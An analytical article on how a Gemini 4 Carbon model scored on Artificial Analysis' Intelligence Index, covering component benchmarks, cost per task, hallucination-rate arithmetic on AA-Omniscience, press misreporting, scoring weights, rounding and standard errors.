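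Opus 5.5 was probably well behind on this test. Google's table includes results from Zapier, which made the benchmark: 53.9% for Carbon, 51.3% for Argon and 42.5% for Opus 5.5. These scores are much lower than Artificial Analysis' and cannot be put in the same table, but they indicate how the models rank.

### Where Carbon trailed

Carbon did worst, relative to the leaders, on AA-Briefcase, the simulated office projects. Its rating of 1,609 was 203 points below Claude Sonnet 5.5's 1,812. The usual Elo formula turns that gap into an expected win rate of

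1 / (1 + 10^(203/400)) = 24%.

If a judge compared one piece of work from Carbon with one from Opus 5.5, Carbon's would win about 25% of the time. This is approximate, because the rating is not based only on such comparisons.

Carbon was also behind Kimi K3.1 Pro (1,678), Meta's Muse Wonder (1,659) and Grok 4.7 (1,638). Even Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, has 1,653 on the later leaderboard. The ratings' margins of error, about ±10 points, are much too small to explain these gaps. The 187-point gap between Carbon and Opus 5.5 is worth 1.4 index points, more than Carbon's overall lead.

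Carbon came close to first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0. It succeeded in 129 of 198 runs, while Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 133. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 118, so Carbon gained about 0.6 index points on Opus from this test.

GDP.pdf mattered less. Carbon scored 28.4%, meeting every criterion in 142 of 500 attempts. It was about five percentage points behind Muse Wonder Full, which made a difference of about a quarter of a point on the index. Scores on this test also don't always rise with effort. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November, got 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at a higher setting.

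FrontierCode 2.0 and CritPt are harder to assess, since Artificial Analysis wrote only that Carbon had made large gains in coding without leading. The overall score narrows the possibilities. Using the weights in the table, Carbon's six known results add up to about 40.1 index points:

| Evaluation | Carbon's index points |
|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 10.3 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 9.7 |
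| AA-Briefcase | 8.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 6.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 3.9 |
| GDP.pdf | 1.4 |

To reach 59, Carbon needed about 18.9 more points from HLE-Diamond, FrontierCode 2.0 and CritPt combined. Opus 5.5 got 19.8 points from those three tests, so Carbon was about 0.9 points behind on them overall, despite leading on HLE-Diamond. That gap could be off by up to half a point because Artificial Analysis rounds the overall score.

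At least 6.8 of Carbon's 18.9 points came from HLE-Diamond, leaving at most about 12.1 for FrontierCode 2.0 and CritPt. Opus 5.5 got 13.0 from those two tests, so Carbon was almost certainly behind on at least one of them. If Carbon matched Opus 5.5's 61% on CritPt, it scored about 40% or lower on FrontierCode, at least about six percentage points behind Opus 5.5.

Carbon's one-point lead over Opus 5.5 is the net result of larger gains and losses on individual tests. Carbon gained about 2.7 points from AA-Omniscience and the two Terminal-Bench tests, but lost 1.4 on AA-Briefcase and about 0.9 on the group of three. The last two tests, AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf, must have given it a net gain of roughly 0.7. Regardless of the totals, someone choosing a model to write board papers would have good reason to prefer Opus 5.5, and someone running scientific analyses would have some reason to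 prefer Carbon.

### The change from Argon

Carbon scored nine points more than Argon on version 5, with gains on most of the tests. About 1.8 of those points came from Terminal-Bench-Science, 0.9 from AA-Briefcase, 0.8 from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 0.7 from AA-Omniscience, for a total of about 4.2. Nearly all of the remaining 4.8 or so points must have come from FrontierCode 2.0, CritPt, HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf, since AutomationBench-AA hardly changed.

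A good part of those 4.8 points probably came from coding. If Carbon scored 40% on FrontierCode 2.0, up from Argon's 25.7%, that improvement alone added about 2.1 points to its index score.

On AA-Briefcase, Carbon's rating rose by 126 points. Artificial Analysis also reported two of the three parts of that rating:

| Part of the AA-Briefcase rating | Argon | Carbon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 1,305 | 1,598 | +293 |
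| Analytical quality | 1,551 | 1,671 | +120 |
| Overall | 1,483 | 1,609 | +126 |

By the usual formula, a judge would prefer Carbon's document to Argon's about 84% of the time if judging only presentation, and about 67% of the time if judging only analysis.

The third part is a set of pass-or-fail checks on whether a document follows the instructions, uses the right evidence and reaches the right conclusions. Artificial Analysis did not report how the result on these checks changed. If the overall rating behaves roughly like an average of its parts, the result must have improved by less than 126 points, and it may not have improved at all. Carbon's office documents looked much better than Argon's and had better analysis, but there is less evidence that they were more often correct.

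Carbon scored lower than Argon on RiemannBench. It was also more likely than Argon to give a wrong answer on AA-Omniscience when it did not know the right one, but its higher accuracy more than made up for this in the index.

### The separate ranking of coding agents

Artificial Analysis also reported Carbon's result on the Coding Agent Index, which tests models inside coding products. Carbon came second with 59 in Antigravity CLI, Google's command-line coding tool, behind Opus 5.5 with 62 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Carbon also scored 59 on the Intelligence Index, but the match is a coincidence. Artificial Analysis pointed out that Google had historically done poorly in this area, which made second place notable.

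Carbon ranks second among single models. On the same day, Artificial Analysis announced a result for GitHub's Copilot Fusion, which splits work between Anthropic and OpenAI models. Fusion scored two points below Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, which would put it about a point above Carbon.

The announcement of Carbon's result ranks Carbon second "on both Terminal-Bench 4.0 (64%) and FrontierCode v1.1 (51%)", behind Opus 5.5 at 56%. The 56% must be Opus 5.5's score on FrontierCode v1.1, because a 56% on Terminal-Bench would have put it behind Carbon. Cognition's own run of FrontierCode v1.1 gave Opus 5.5 a similar score, 54.6%.

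None of these percentages belongs in the table of nine evaluations. FrontierCode 1.1 is the easier predecessor of FrontierCode 2.0, the test in the index, so comparing Carbon's 51% on 1.1 with Opus 5.5's 46% on 2.0 would wrongly suggest that Carbon was better at programming. On the same version of the test, Opus 5.5 scored five percentage points higher than Carbon.

Both rankings use Terminal-Bench 4.0, but with different harnesses. Carbon scored 65.2% in the Intelligence Index's simple harness and 64% in Antigravity CLI, so Google's own product gave it no advantage. Opus 5.5 scored 59.6% in the simple harness. If the announcement means that it was ahead of Carbon on both tests, Opus 5.5 must have scored at least 64% in Claude Code, a gain of more than four percentage points.

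That would fit the overall scores, where Carbon led Opus 5.5 by one point on the general index but trailed it by three on the Coding Agent Index, which tests models inside coding products. Programmers use a model together with such a product, so the second index is probably the better guide for them. Artificial Analysis later rescored both models on the Coding Agent Index, and both scores fell but the gap stayed at three points.

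### Cost, tokens and the launch discount

At standard prices, an average Intelligence Index task cost $7.76 with Carbon.

| Model | Index score | Cost per task | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59 | $7.76 | 123,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 58 | $10.04 | 173,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 | $6.25 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 50 | $7.68 | – |

Carbon cost 23% less than Opus 5.5 and 24% more than GPT-6 Astra. It compares most favorably with Argon, since Google's customers would get nine more index points for eight cents more per task.

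Carbon cost $2.28 less per task than Opus 5.5. The two models have the same list price, so the difference came from how they did the tasks. Carbon wrote 29% fewer output tokens, including reasoning. At $20 per million tokens, output cost about $2.46 per task for Carbon and $3.46 for Opus 5.5, which accounts for about $1.00 of the difference.

The remaining $1.28 comes from input, which made up about two thirds of the bill for both models. In a task with many steps, a harness typically keeps resending the model the record of its work so far. Providers charge less for cached input, meaning text they have recently processed and stored, and Google's 95% discount brings the price down to $0.20 per million tokens. The list price alone is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a long task, which also depends heavily on the number of steps and how much of the input the provider has cached.

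Google also halved all of Carbon's prices at launch, to $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those rates the average task would have cost about $3.88, less than with GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis used standard prices in all its comparisons because the discount was temporary. Google had not said when Carbon's discount would end, though Argon's equivalent discount was set to end on 30 November. Willison later wrote that the prices of both models would double on 1 December.

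The discount lasted about five weeks, and at first only Fairwind members could get it. For anyone planning to use Carbon for longer, $7.76 was the more realistic figure.

Carbon was also slow. Artificial Analysis measured about 57 output tokens per second in November. At that speed, an average task takes about 36 minutes.

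## The hallucination figures and how they were reported

Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 11% for Carbon, the second lowest of any model it had tested. Google's earlier Argon had the lowest, at 4%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had 50%. Some of the press mistakenly reported that Carbon made things up less than any other model because it had the best net score on AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge.

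These percentages are easy to misread. A hallucination rate of 11% does not mean that 11% of Carbon's answers were wrong.

### The questions and the grading

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built the original version of the test at Artificial Analysis and described it in *AA-Omniscience*. An automated system based on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences, and the humanities and social sciences. It then revised or discarded questions that were too easy or too vague. For example, one draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases could fit that description, so the revised question specifies the 2020 Privy Council case.

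Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a name, number or date. The model has no search engine, documents or other tools. Its instructions are to reply with only the answer, or to say so if it does not know, because that is better than a wrong answer.

A second model grades the replies. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the four possible grades with a question about the energy content of coal coke, whose correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is not precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. A model that replies that it isn't certain of the value is graded as not having attempted the question.

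The original grading instructions also cover hedged answers. For example, if a model's answer is that it does not know who proposed a thought experiment, but it suggests two possible people, the grader marks the question as not attempted, even if one of the names is right. A model that hedges therefore avoids the penalty for a wrong answer but gets no credit if one of its suggestions is correct.

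Version 1.1 keeps this design. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* names GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, as the grader. The new question set is slightly harder. Artificial Analysis found that models scored an average of two points lower on it than on the original, though the median difference was 0.6 points.

Anyone with access to Carbon could roughly check its results by running the published sample, even though most of the questions are private. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the sample and on the private questions and found a correlation of 0.991, with an average difference of 0.2 points.

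### The counts behind the percentages

Suppose a model gets *c* of *N* questions right and *w* wrong. The rest are questions it declined or answered only partially. The three published measures are then

accuracy = *c* / *N*

hallucination rate = *w* / (*N* − *c*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *w*) / *N*.

The hallucination rate ignores the questions that the model got right and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to the others.

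Carbon's accuracy was 58%, or about 1,740 of 3,000 questions. Its hallucination rate of 11% means that it answered about 139 of the remaining 1,260 wrongly and declined or partially answered the other 1,121. These rounded figures give a net score of 53.4, slightly below the published 54, so Carbon's exact accuracy must be a little higher than 58% or its exact hallucination rate a little lower than 11%.

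For Opus 5.5 at max effort, Artificial Analysis stated the net score (48) and the hallucination rate (50%) but not the accuracy. The accuracy *A* follows from the other two:

*A* − 0.5 × (1 − *A*) = 0.48, so *A* = 0.98 / 1.5 = 65%.

That is about 1,960 right answers and 520 wrong ones. The estimate is plausible because the leaderboard lists Opus 5.5 at 66% at a different effort level, xhigh. A similar calculation gives Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate from its published accuracy and net score.

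| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1,740 | 139 | 1,121 | 58% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 1,960 | 520 | 520 | 65% (derived) | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 2,040 | 660 | 300 | 68% | 69% (derived) | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1,440 | 62 | 1,498 | 48% | 4% | 46 |

Opus 5.5 gave about 220 more correct answers than Carbon, but also about 380 more wrong ones. Excluding partial answers, about 93% of the answers Carbon gave were correct, compared with about 79% for Opus 5.5.

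Fable 5.1 and Argon had the same net score for nearly opposite reasons. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model and answered at least 90% of the questions, but about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Argon answered about half the questions and got 96% of those right.

Carbon's hallucination rate was nearly three times Argon's, but Carbon also answered about 380 more questions, with 300 more right answers and 77 more wrong ones. If the increase is treated as a batch of new answers, about four in five were right. Most people would probably accept that trade, though someone who cannot check the answers might not.

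### What the press reported

On launch day, Franzen correctly reported in VentureBeat that Carbon had a higher hallucination rate than its predecessor, Argon. Six days later, on 3 November, Martindale (2026) called Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate" in the headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* for Tom's Hardware, without limiting the comparison to any group of models.

That is wrong, because Argon gave fewer wrong answers than Carbon, both in total and as a share of the answers it gave, and had a lower hallucination rate. It would have been correct to say that Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate of any model that scored above 50 on the Intelligence Index, since Argon scored exactly 50.

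On 13 November, Voss (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, an article for Auton AI News, that Carbon's hallucination rate was 4.2% on AA-Omniscience v1.1, as updated on 7 November. Voss called this the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. It is less than half the 11% that Artificial Analysis had published, and the difference could have several causes.

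One possibility is that 4.2% is the share of all 3,000 questions that Carbon answered wrongly, but this doesn't quite match the other figures. The 139 wrong answers are 4.6% of the questions, and even the most favorable rounding (an accuracy of 58.5% and a hallucination rate of 10.5%) gives about 4.4%. Wrong answers as a share of only the questions Carbon answered are further off, at about 7%.

Artificial Analysis could also have regraded Carbon's answers. To reach 4.2%, it would have had to cut the number of wrong answers from about 139 to about 53. That would be a very large correction for a test whose questions it had just cleaned up.

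Argon's hallucination rate fits better. It rounds to 4% and was the lowest of any model, and Argon's accuracy of 48% is just above the 45% cutoff. Voss may have attributed Argon's figure to Carbon.

The figure could also belong to Carbon at a lower effort level. Artificial Analysis lists the same model separately at different effort levels, and a model that reasons less might decline more questions. At the start of November, the three lowest rates on its leaderboard were 4% for Argon, 11% for Carbon at high effort and 14% for Command A+, so a second Carbon entry at 4.2% would have to have been added later. Voss gives no effort level, so it is hard to choose between the last two explanations.

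In either case, the model that scored 59 on the Intelligence Index was Carbon at high effort, which had a rate of 11%, not 4.2%. Another reason to be careful with the article is that it describes Carbon as unreleased. Franzen (2026) reported in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* that Google had made it generally available three days earlier.

Writers were misreading hallucination rates well before Carbon. In *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, DeepLearning.AI defined the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reported 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Under that definition, correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142% of the total. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions that the model did not answer correctly. It answered 88% of those wrongly, or about 40% of all questions.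 Subtracting that from its 54% accuracy gives a net score of about 13, the score DeepLearning.AI reported.

TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* was more careful with an even higher figure, Gemini 3 Flash's 91% hallucination rate. It explained that the rate meant the model made up an answer 91% of the time when it should have admitted to not knowing, not that 91% of all its answers were false.

### Why models guess

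Most AI benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while a blank earns nothing. Jackson and colleagues cite *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by researchers at OpenAI, which attributes much of the hallucination problem to this kind of scoring. Training models to do well on tests that reward guessing also trains them to be overconfident. AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which is meant to reverse the incentive.

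When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude Opus 4.1 came first with a net score of 4.8 and an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed the lead of Anthropic's models to low hallucination rates, and the positions of OpenAI's and xAI's models mainly to higher accuracy.

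A year later, Google had the two lowest rates and Opus 5.5 was at 50%. Opus's hallucination rate had barely changed. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy and net score imply that it answered about 31% of all questions wrongly, which is a rate of about 49%. The standard for a low rate had changed, and the figures do not suggest that Anthropic's models became more prone to hallucinate. Opus 5.5 also answers fewer questions wrongly than Opus 4.1, about 17% of the total, because it answers more of them correctly.

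Google's change was much larger. From Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Carbon, accuracy rose from 54% to 58% and the net score rose from 13 to 54. Carbon was tested on slightly harder questions, so its advantage in knowledge is probably more than four points, but the change of questions cannot explain the 41-point rise in net score. Most of that rise came from Carbon declining questions that the older model would have answered wrongly.

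This suggests that developers can largely train a model not to guess, at least on a test like this one. Voss describes hallucination as built into how language models work, because they generate the most plausible next word whether or not it is correct. That may be true of the basic mechanism, but the hallucination rate still fell from 88% to 4% in about ten months.

### How much a wrong answer should cost

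The net score adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. The ranking depends on this choice of penalty. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could subtract only half a point. The table below uses the counts above to show the net score under different penalties, in points per wrong answer.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Carbon | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 | Argon |
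|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 65 | 68 | 48 |
| Half a right answer | 56 | 57 | 57 | 47 |
| One right answer (the actual rule) | 54 | 48 | 46 | 46 |
| Four right answers | 40 | −4 | −20 | 40 |

With the half-point penalty, Carbon falls slightly behind both Anthropic models. It overtakes Opus 5.5 once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.6 times the credit for a right one. Argon catches up with Carbon when the penalty is about four times that credit, and is the better choice above that.

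The right penalty depends on the work. A programmer who asks for the name of a function will find out within seconds if it doesn't exist, so a wrong answer does little harm and Opus 5.5's extra knowledge is worth having. For legal work, even a penalty of four seems low, because a lawyer who relies on an invented case may not learn of the mistake until a judge points it out. Voss describes a sanctions order of more than $110,000 against two attorneys whose briefs included 15 nonexistent cases.

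### When an extra answer pays in the index

The index uses accuracy and the hallucination rate instead of the net score:

index points = 10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate).

This formula is more favorable to cautious models. Argon gets 9.6 points from it and Opus 5.5 gets 9.0, although Opus 5.5 has the higher net score. A model that declined every question would get 5 points, the same as one that answered every question and got half right.

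Suppose Carbon is about to decline a question but could answer it instead, with probability *p* of being right. A right answer adds 10 / 3,000 = 0.00333 index points through accuracy. It also leaves fewer questions in the denominator of the hallucination rate, which raises the rate slightly and costs 5 × 139 / 1,260² = 0.00044 points. The total gain is 0.00290 points. A wrong answer costs 5 / 1,260 = 0.00397 points. Answering therefore pays only if

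0.00290 × *p* > 0.00397 × (1 − *p*),

which means *p* has to be above about 58%. (It is a coincidence that this is also Carbon's accuracy.) Under the net score the threshold is always 50%, and on a test that counts only accuracy it is zero.

In general, for a model with accuracy *A* and hallucination rate *H*, the threshold is

1 / (2 × (1 − *A*) + 1 − *H*).

This gives 50% for Argon, 58% for Carbon and 84% for Opus 5.5. The threshold rises with accuracy because a model that gets more questions right has fewer remaining questions, so each wrong answer changes its hallucination rate more. The threshold also rises with the hallucination rate.

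The formula gives Fable 5.1 a threshold above 100%. Going by the rounded figures, Fable 5.1 would lose about 0.0002 index points by correctly answering a question it had declined. Its accuracy would go up, but its 660 wrong answers would be a larger share of the questions it did not answer correctly. The effect is too small to matter for any ranking, but a knowledge test should not take points away for a right answer. Using the net score in the index would avoid the problem.

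The incentive to abstain is large enough for a developer to notice. If Opus 5.5 could identify 360 of its least certain answers, 260 of them wrong and 100 right, and declined those questions instead, its accuracy would fall by about three percentage points, to 62%, and its hallucination rate would fall from 50% to 23%. Its index score would rise by about one point without any increase in its knowledge. The change would help users who prefer a model that admits uncertainty, but not users who would rather have its best guess.

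### What a low rate means in ordinary use

A low hallucination rate does not guarantee that a model's answers are usually right. In the original test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 26%, far below GPT-5's 81%. But Haiku 4.5 answered 16% of the questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, so when it answered, it was right about 42% of the time, compared with about 44% for GPT-5. This is less of a concern for Carbon, which does well on both measures.

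The test conditions also differ from ordinary use. The AA-Omniscience prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, an instruction most chatbot users don't give. Carbon might guess more often without it. Models also answer one hard question at a time, briefly, and the questions were chosen partly because earlier models had trouble with them. In a long report, a model may state hundreds of facts, most of them easier, with no natural point at which to decline.

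Many products also let a model search for answers, so a question that Carbon declines in the test could lead to a search in practice. Jackson and colleagues expect cautious models to suit such products, since a model that overestimates its knowledge may not search when it should. This is plausible, but AA-Omniscience cannot confirm it because it gives the models no tools.

Tests with similar names can measure different things. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that Gemini 3 Pro led its FACTS suite of factuality tests with a score of 68.8%. The suite includes answering questions from memory, with search and from images. It also reported 72.1% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual answers, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On AA-Omniscience, the same generation of model gave a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, for 88% of the questions it did not get right.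 These results are compatible because a model can know more than its rivals and still guess when it doesn't know the answer.

Voss compares Carbon's supposed 4.2% with rates from a leaderboard by the company Vectara, on which Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model, had 3.3%. That leaderboard tests how models summarize a text they are given, so the two numbers aren't comparable, and the lower rate doesn't show that Flash is more truthful than Carbon. On AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as an example of high knowledge combined with low reliability.

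Artificial Analysis also runs a test closer to professional work, based on 120 private legal tasks from the company Harvey. According to Artificial Analysis, a document gets no credit if it contains any material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. For a law firm, Carbon's result on a test like that would be more useful than its 11% on AA-Omniscience.

Results can also vary by subject. In the original test, Claude Opus 4.1 was the most reliable model in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. All the questions were in English, and many of the sources came from English-speaking countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom. Carbon's overall rate is therefore weak evidence of how often it would invent an answer to, say, a question in Portuguese about Brazilian tax law.

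## What a one-point gap can and cannot show

Artificial Analysis gives index scores as whole numbers. Carbon's 59 could be any score from 58.5 to just under 59.5, and Opus 5.5's 58 any score from 57.5 to just under 58.5. Carbon's lead before rounding was therefore between just above zero and just under two points. If every pair of scores in those ranges is equally likely, there is a 75% chance that the lead was between 0.5 and 1.5 points, and a 12.5% chance that it was smaller than 0.5.

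Rounding can also make a small gap look bigger than a large one. Scores of 58.51 and 58.49 would appear as 59 and 58, while scores of 58.49 and 57.51 would appear as a tie. Rounding also seems to have affected the separate Coding Agent Index in November, when Artificial Analysis gave Google's Gemini 4 Neon a 59 and Carbon a 55 but said Neon led by three points. The company probably subtracted the unrounded scores, which can differ by little more than three points when the rounded ones differ by four.

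The unrounded index scores would show how large Carbon's lead was, but Artificial Analysis also uses whole numbers on its model pages. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, for example, lists that model's score as 65. Google copies the whole numbers into its tables.

Adding up the component scores doesn't recover the decimals either. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka (2026) explains that the category averages in an online gallery of language models can differ from the official totals because the component scores are rounded and the AA-Briefcase rating on the company's website can drift from the frozen one in the index. Two of the nine component scores for Opus 5.5 are also missing.

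### The lead by weight

For each component with known scores for both models, the table shows how many index points it added to or subtracted from Carbon's lead.

| Component | Weight | Carbon minus Opus 5.5 (percentage points) | Effect on Carbon's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, not hallucinating | 5% | +39 | +1.95 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | −7.3 | −0.73 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | +5.7 | +0.86 |
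| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | +5.6 | +0.56 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | −9.35 | −1.40 |
| Total of the above | 55% | | about +1.2 |
| The five other tests together | 45% | | between −1.2 and +0.8 |

The last row follows from rounding. If the true lead was exactly one point, Opus 5.5 was about 0.2 points ahead on the other five tests combined.

The AA-Briefcase figure is slightly uncertain because Opus 5.5's rating comes from a later leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the test with 1,812, so Opus 5.5's frozen rating cannot have been higher than that, and Carbon lost at most 1.5 points there.

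Carbon's low hallucination rate had the largest effect of any component in the table. It contributed 1.95 points in Carbon's favor, almost as much as the largest lead that rounding allows. The measure has a weight of only 5%, but the two models were very far apart on it.

### What other weights would do

If Artificial Analysis gave all of AA-Omniscience's 15% weight to accuracy, Carbon would get 15 × 0.58 = 8.7 points from the test instead of 10.25, and Opus 5.5 would get 15 × 0.653 = 9.8 instead of 9.0. The gap would move by about 2.3 points in Opus 5.5's favor. Rounding in the published accuracy and hallucination figures could make the shift as small as 2.2 points, but that is still more than Carbon's largest possible lead, so Opus 5.5 would have ranked higher whatever the unrounded scores were.

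The table shows this and three other changes. A negative number means that Opus 5.5 leads.

| Weighting | Carbon's lead if it was really 1.0 | Range allowed by rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Actual version 5 weights | 1.0 | 0 to 2.0 |
| All of AA-Omniscience's 15% on accuracy | −1.3 | −2.3 to −0.3 |
| Hallucination dropped, all other weights scaled up | −1.0 | −2.1 to 0.1 |
| AA-Omniscience counted by its net score | 0.7 | −0.3 to 1.7 |
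| AA-Briefcase dropped, all other weights scaled up | 2.8 | 1.6 to 4.0 |

If the true lead was one point, small changes to the index's weights would erase it. Moving a little over two percentage points of weight from hallucination to accuracy would be enough, as would raising AA-Briefcase's weight from 15% to about 23% and shrinking the other weights in proportion.

Other reasonable choices would help Carbon. If all nine tests were weighted equally, its lead would probably grow to between 1.6 and 2 points, because AA-Briefcase and FrontierCode 2.0, on which Carbon trailed or at best tied, would count for less, and AutomationBench-AA, on which it came first, would count for more.

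The conversion of Elo ratings to percentages also affects how much an Elo gap counts toward the index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* says the company may change the conversion as models improve. If the company divided by 1,500 instead of 2,000, Carbon would lose another 0.5 points to Opus 5.5 on AA-Briefcase, about half of its one-point lead.

Whether hallucination belongs in the index depends on what the index is for. Artificial Analysis calls the index a "composite measure of model capabilities across tasks reflecting real-world usage today", a description that covers both capability and usefulness.

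One can reasonably argue that a measure of capability should leave out hallucination. Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than Carbon, and its wrong answers to other questions do not reduce its knowledge. A developer can also lower a model's hallucination rate without teaching it anything. The counterargument is that recognizing the limits of one's knowledge is also an ability, and many models lacked it until recently.

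The case for counting hallucination is stronger if the index is meant to measure usefulness, because a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. But a 5% weight is no more natural than 3% or 8%, and Artificial Analysis used 4% in version 4.1.

Carbon's first place depended on a judgment about how much wrong answers matter. That judgment is defensible, and Artificial Analysis published it before publishing Carbon's score, but a reader who disagrees with it has good reason to put Opus 5.5 first.

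### Rerunning the tests and choosing new ones

Chance affects the scores in two ways. Models usually produce different output each time they attempt a task, so running the same tests again would give somewhat different scores. The tasks are also only a sample of those the benchmark's creators could have chosen, and another sample might suit one model better. The first could change the ranking if Artificial Analysis repeated the tests, and both make it less certain that Carbon is better at this kind of work in general.

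The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score. A measured score falls within two standard errors of the value it estimates about 95% of the time.

Terminal-Bench-Science is a convenient example because every attempt either passes or fails. With a pass rate of 60% over the 210 attempts, three at each of 70 tasks, the variance of a single attempt is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Part of that variance, a share *s*, comes from luck within tasks, and the rest comes from some tasks being harder than others. The two standard errors are then

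rerunning the same tasks: √(*s* × 0.24 / 210)

drawing new tasks: √(*s* × 0.24 / 210 + (1 − *s*) × 0.24 / 70).

| How the model performs | Standard error, same tasks | Standard error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| It has a 60% chance on every task | 3.4 points | 3.4 points |
| Luck and task difficulty each explain half the variance | 2.4 points | 4.8 points |
| It always passes 60% of the tasks and always fails the rest | 0 points | 5.9 points |

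These are percentage points. The test makes up 15% of the index, so its standard error for new tasks amounts to 0.5 to 0.9 index points. This test alone can therefore contribute an error nearly as large as Carbon's lead over Opus 5.5.

More runs would reduce only part of this error, and adding tasks is more effective. With 30 attempts per task instead of three, the standard error for new tasks in the middle row would fall from 4.8 to 4.2 points, at ten times the cost.

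The same calculation gives a rough estimate for the whole index. The table below uses the even split between luck and difficulty for every test and treats every score as pass or fail, which slightly overstates the error on tests with partial credit. The table leaves out AA-Briefcase.

| Test | Tasks | Same tasks (index points) | New tasks (index points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
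| CritPt v2 hard subset | 40 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| The four other tests combined | 4,757 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Total for one model | | about 0.6 | about 1.2 |

(The errors do not simply add up, because chance errors on different tests partly cancel. The total is the square root of the sum of their squares.)

Almost all of the error comes from four tests that make up half the index but have only 308 tasks between them. AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond have thousands of questions and add very little error. Carbon's advantage on AA-Omniscience is therefore strong evidence that it gives far fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 5.5 on questions like these. Its advantage on Terminal-Bench-Science is much less certain.

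AA-Briefcase is harder to include. Its ratings have a margin of error of about ±10 Elo points, which is less than 0.1 index points, but this margin probably doesn't account for the choice of projects. The 91 tasks come from only four simulated projects, and tasks from the same project share files and a subject. A model that happens to suit one project may therefore do well on 20 or more tasks. If results within a project had a correlation of just 0.1, the 91 tasks would provide about as much information as 29 unrelated ones.

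### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Carbon and Opus 5.5 attempted the same tasks. An unusually hard set of new tasks would probably lower both scores, and the gap between them would change less than either score. The standard error of the gap for new tasks is therefore probably smaller than it would be if the errors in the two scores were independent. In that case it would be √2 times the standard error of each score, or about 1.7 index points.

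For two models with equal standard errors,

standard error of the gap = standard error of one score × √(2 × (1 − *r*)),

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' results across tasks. With no correlation this is the √2 above. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap is the same as that of a single score, about 1.2 index points. With a correlation of 0.8, it would be about 0.8.

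On Terminal-Bench-Science, for instance, Carbon was 5.7 percentage points ahead. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of that gap would be 6.8 points. If their correlation were 0.5, it would be 4.8 points, and Carbon's lead would be about 1.2 standard errors, which is only suggestive.

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) sets out these methods for language models, with formulas for single scores, paired comparisons and questions that come in related groups, like the AA-Briefcase tasks. Miller hopes that researchers will treat evaluations as experiments "rather than a series of contests to produce the largest number". He recommends publishing standard errors, the differences between pairs of models, the standard errors of those differences and the correlations between scores. Artificial Analysis could do this even for private tests, since these figures would not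 reveal any questions.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarizes later work on the subject. Wang (2025) separated noise in models' answers from noise in the choice of questions and found that paired comparisons can be several times more powerful. Messing (2026) found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. In the rough estimate above, a standard error covering only reruns would be too small by about half.

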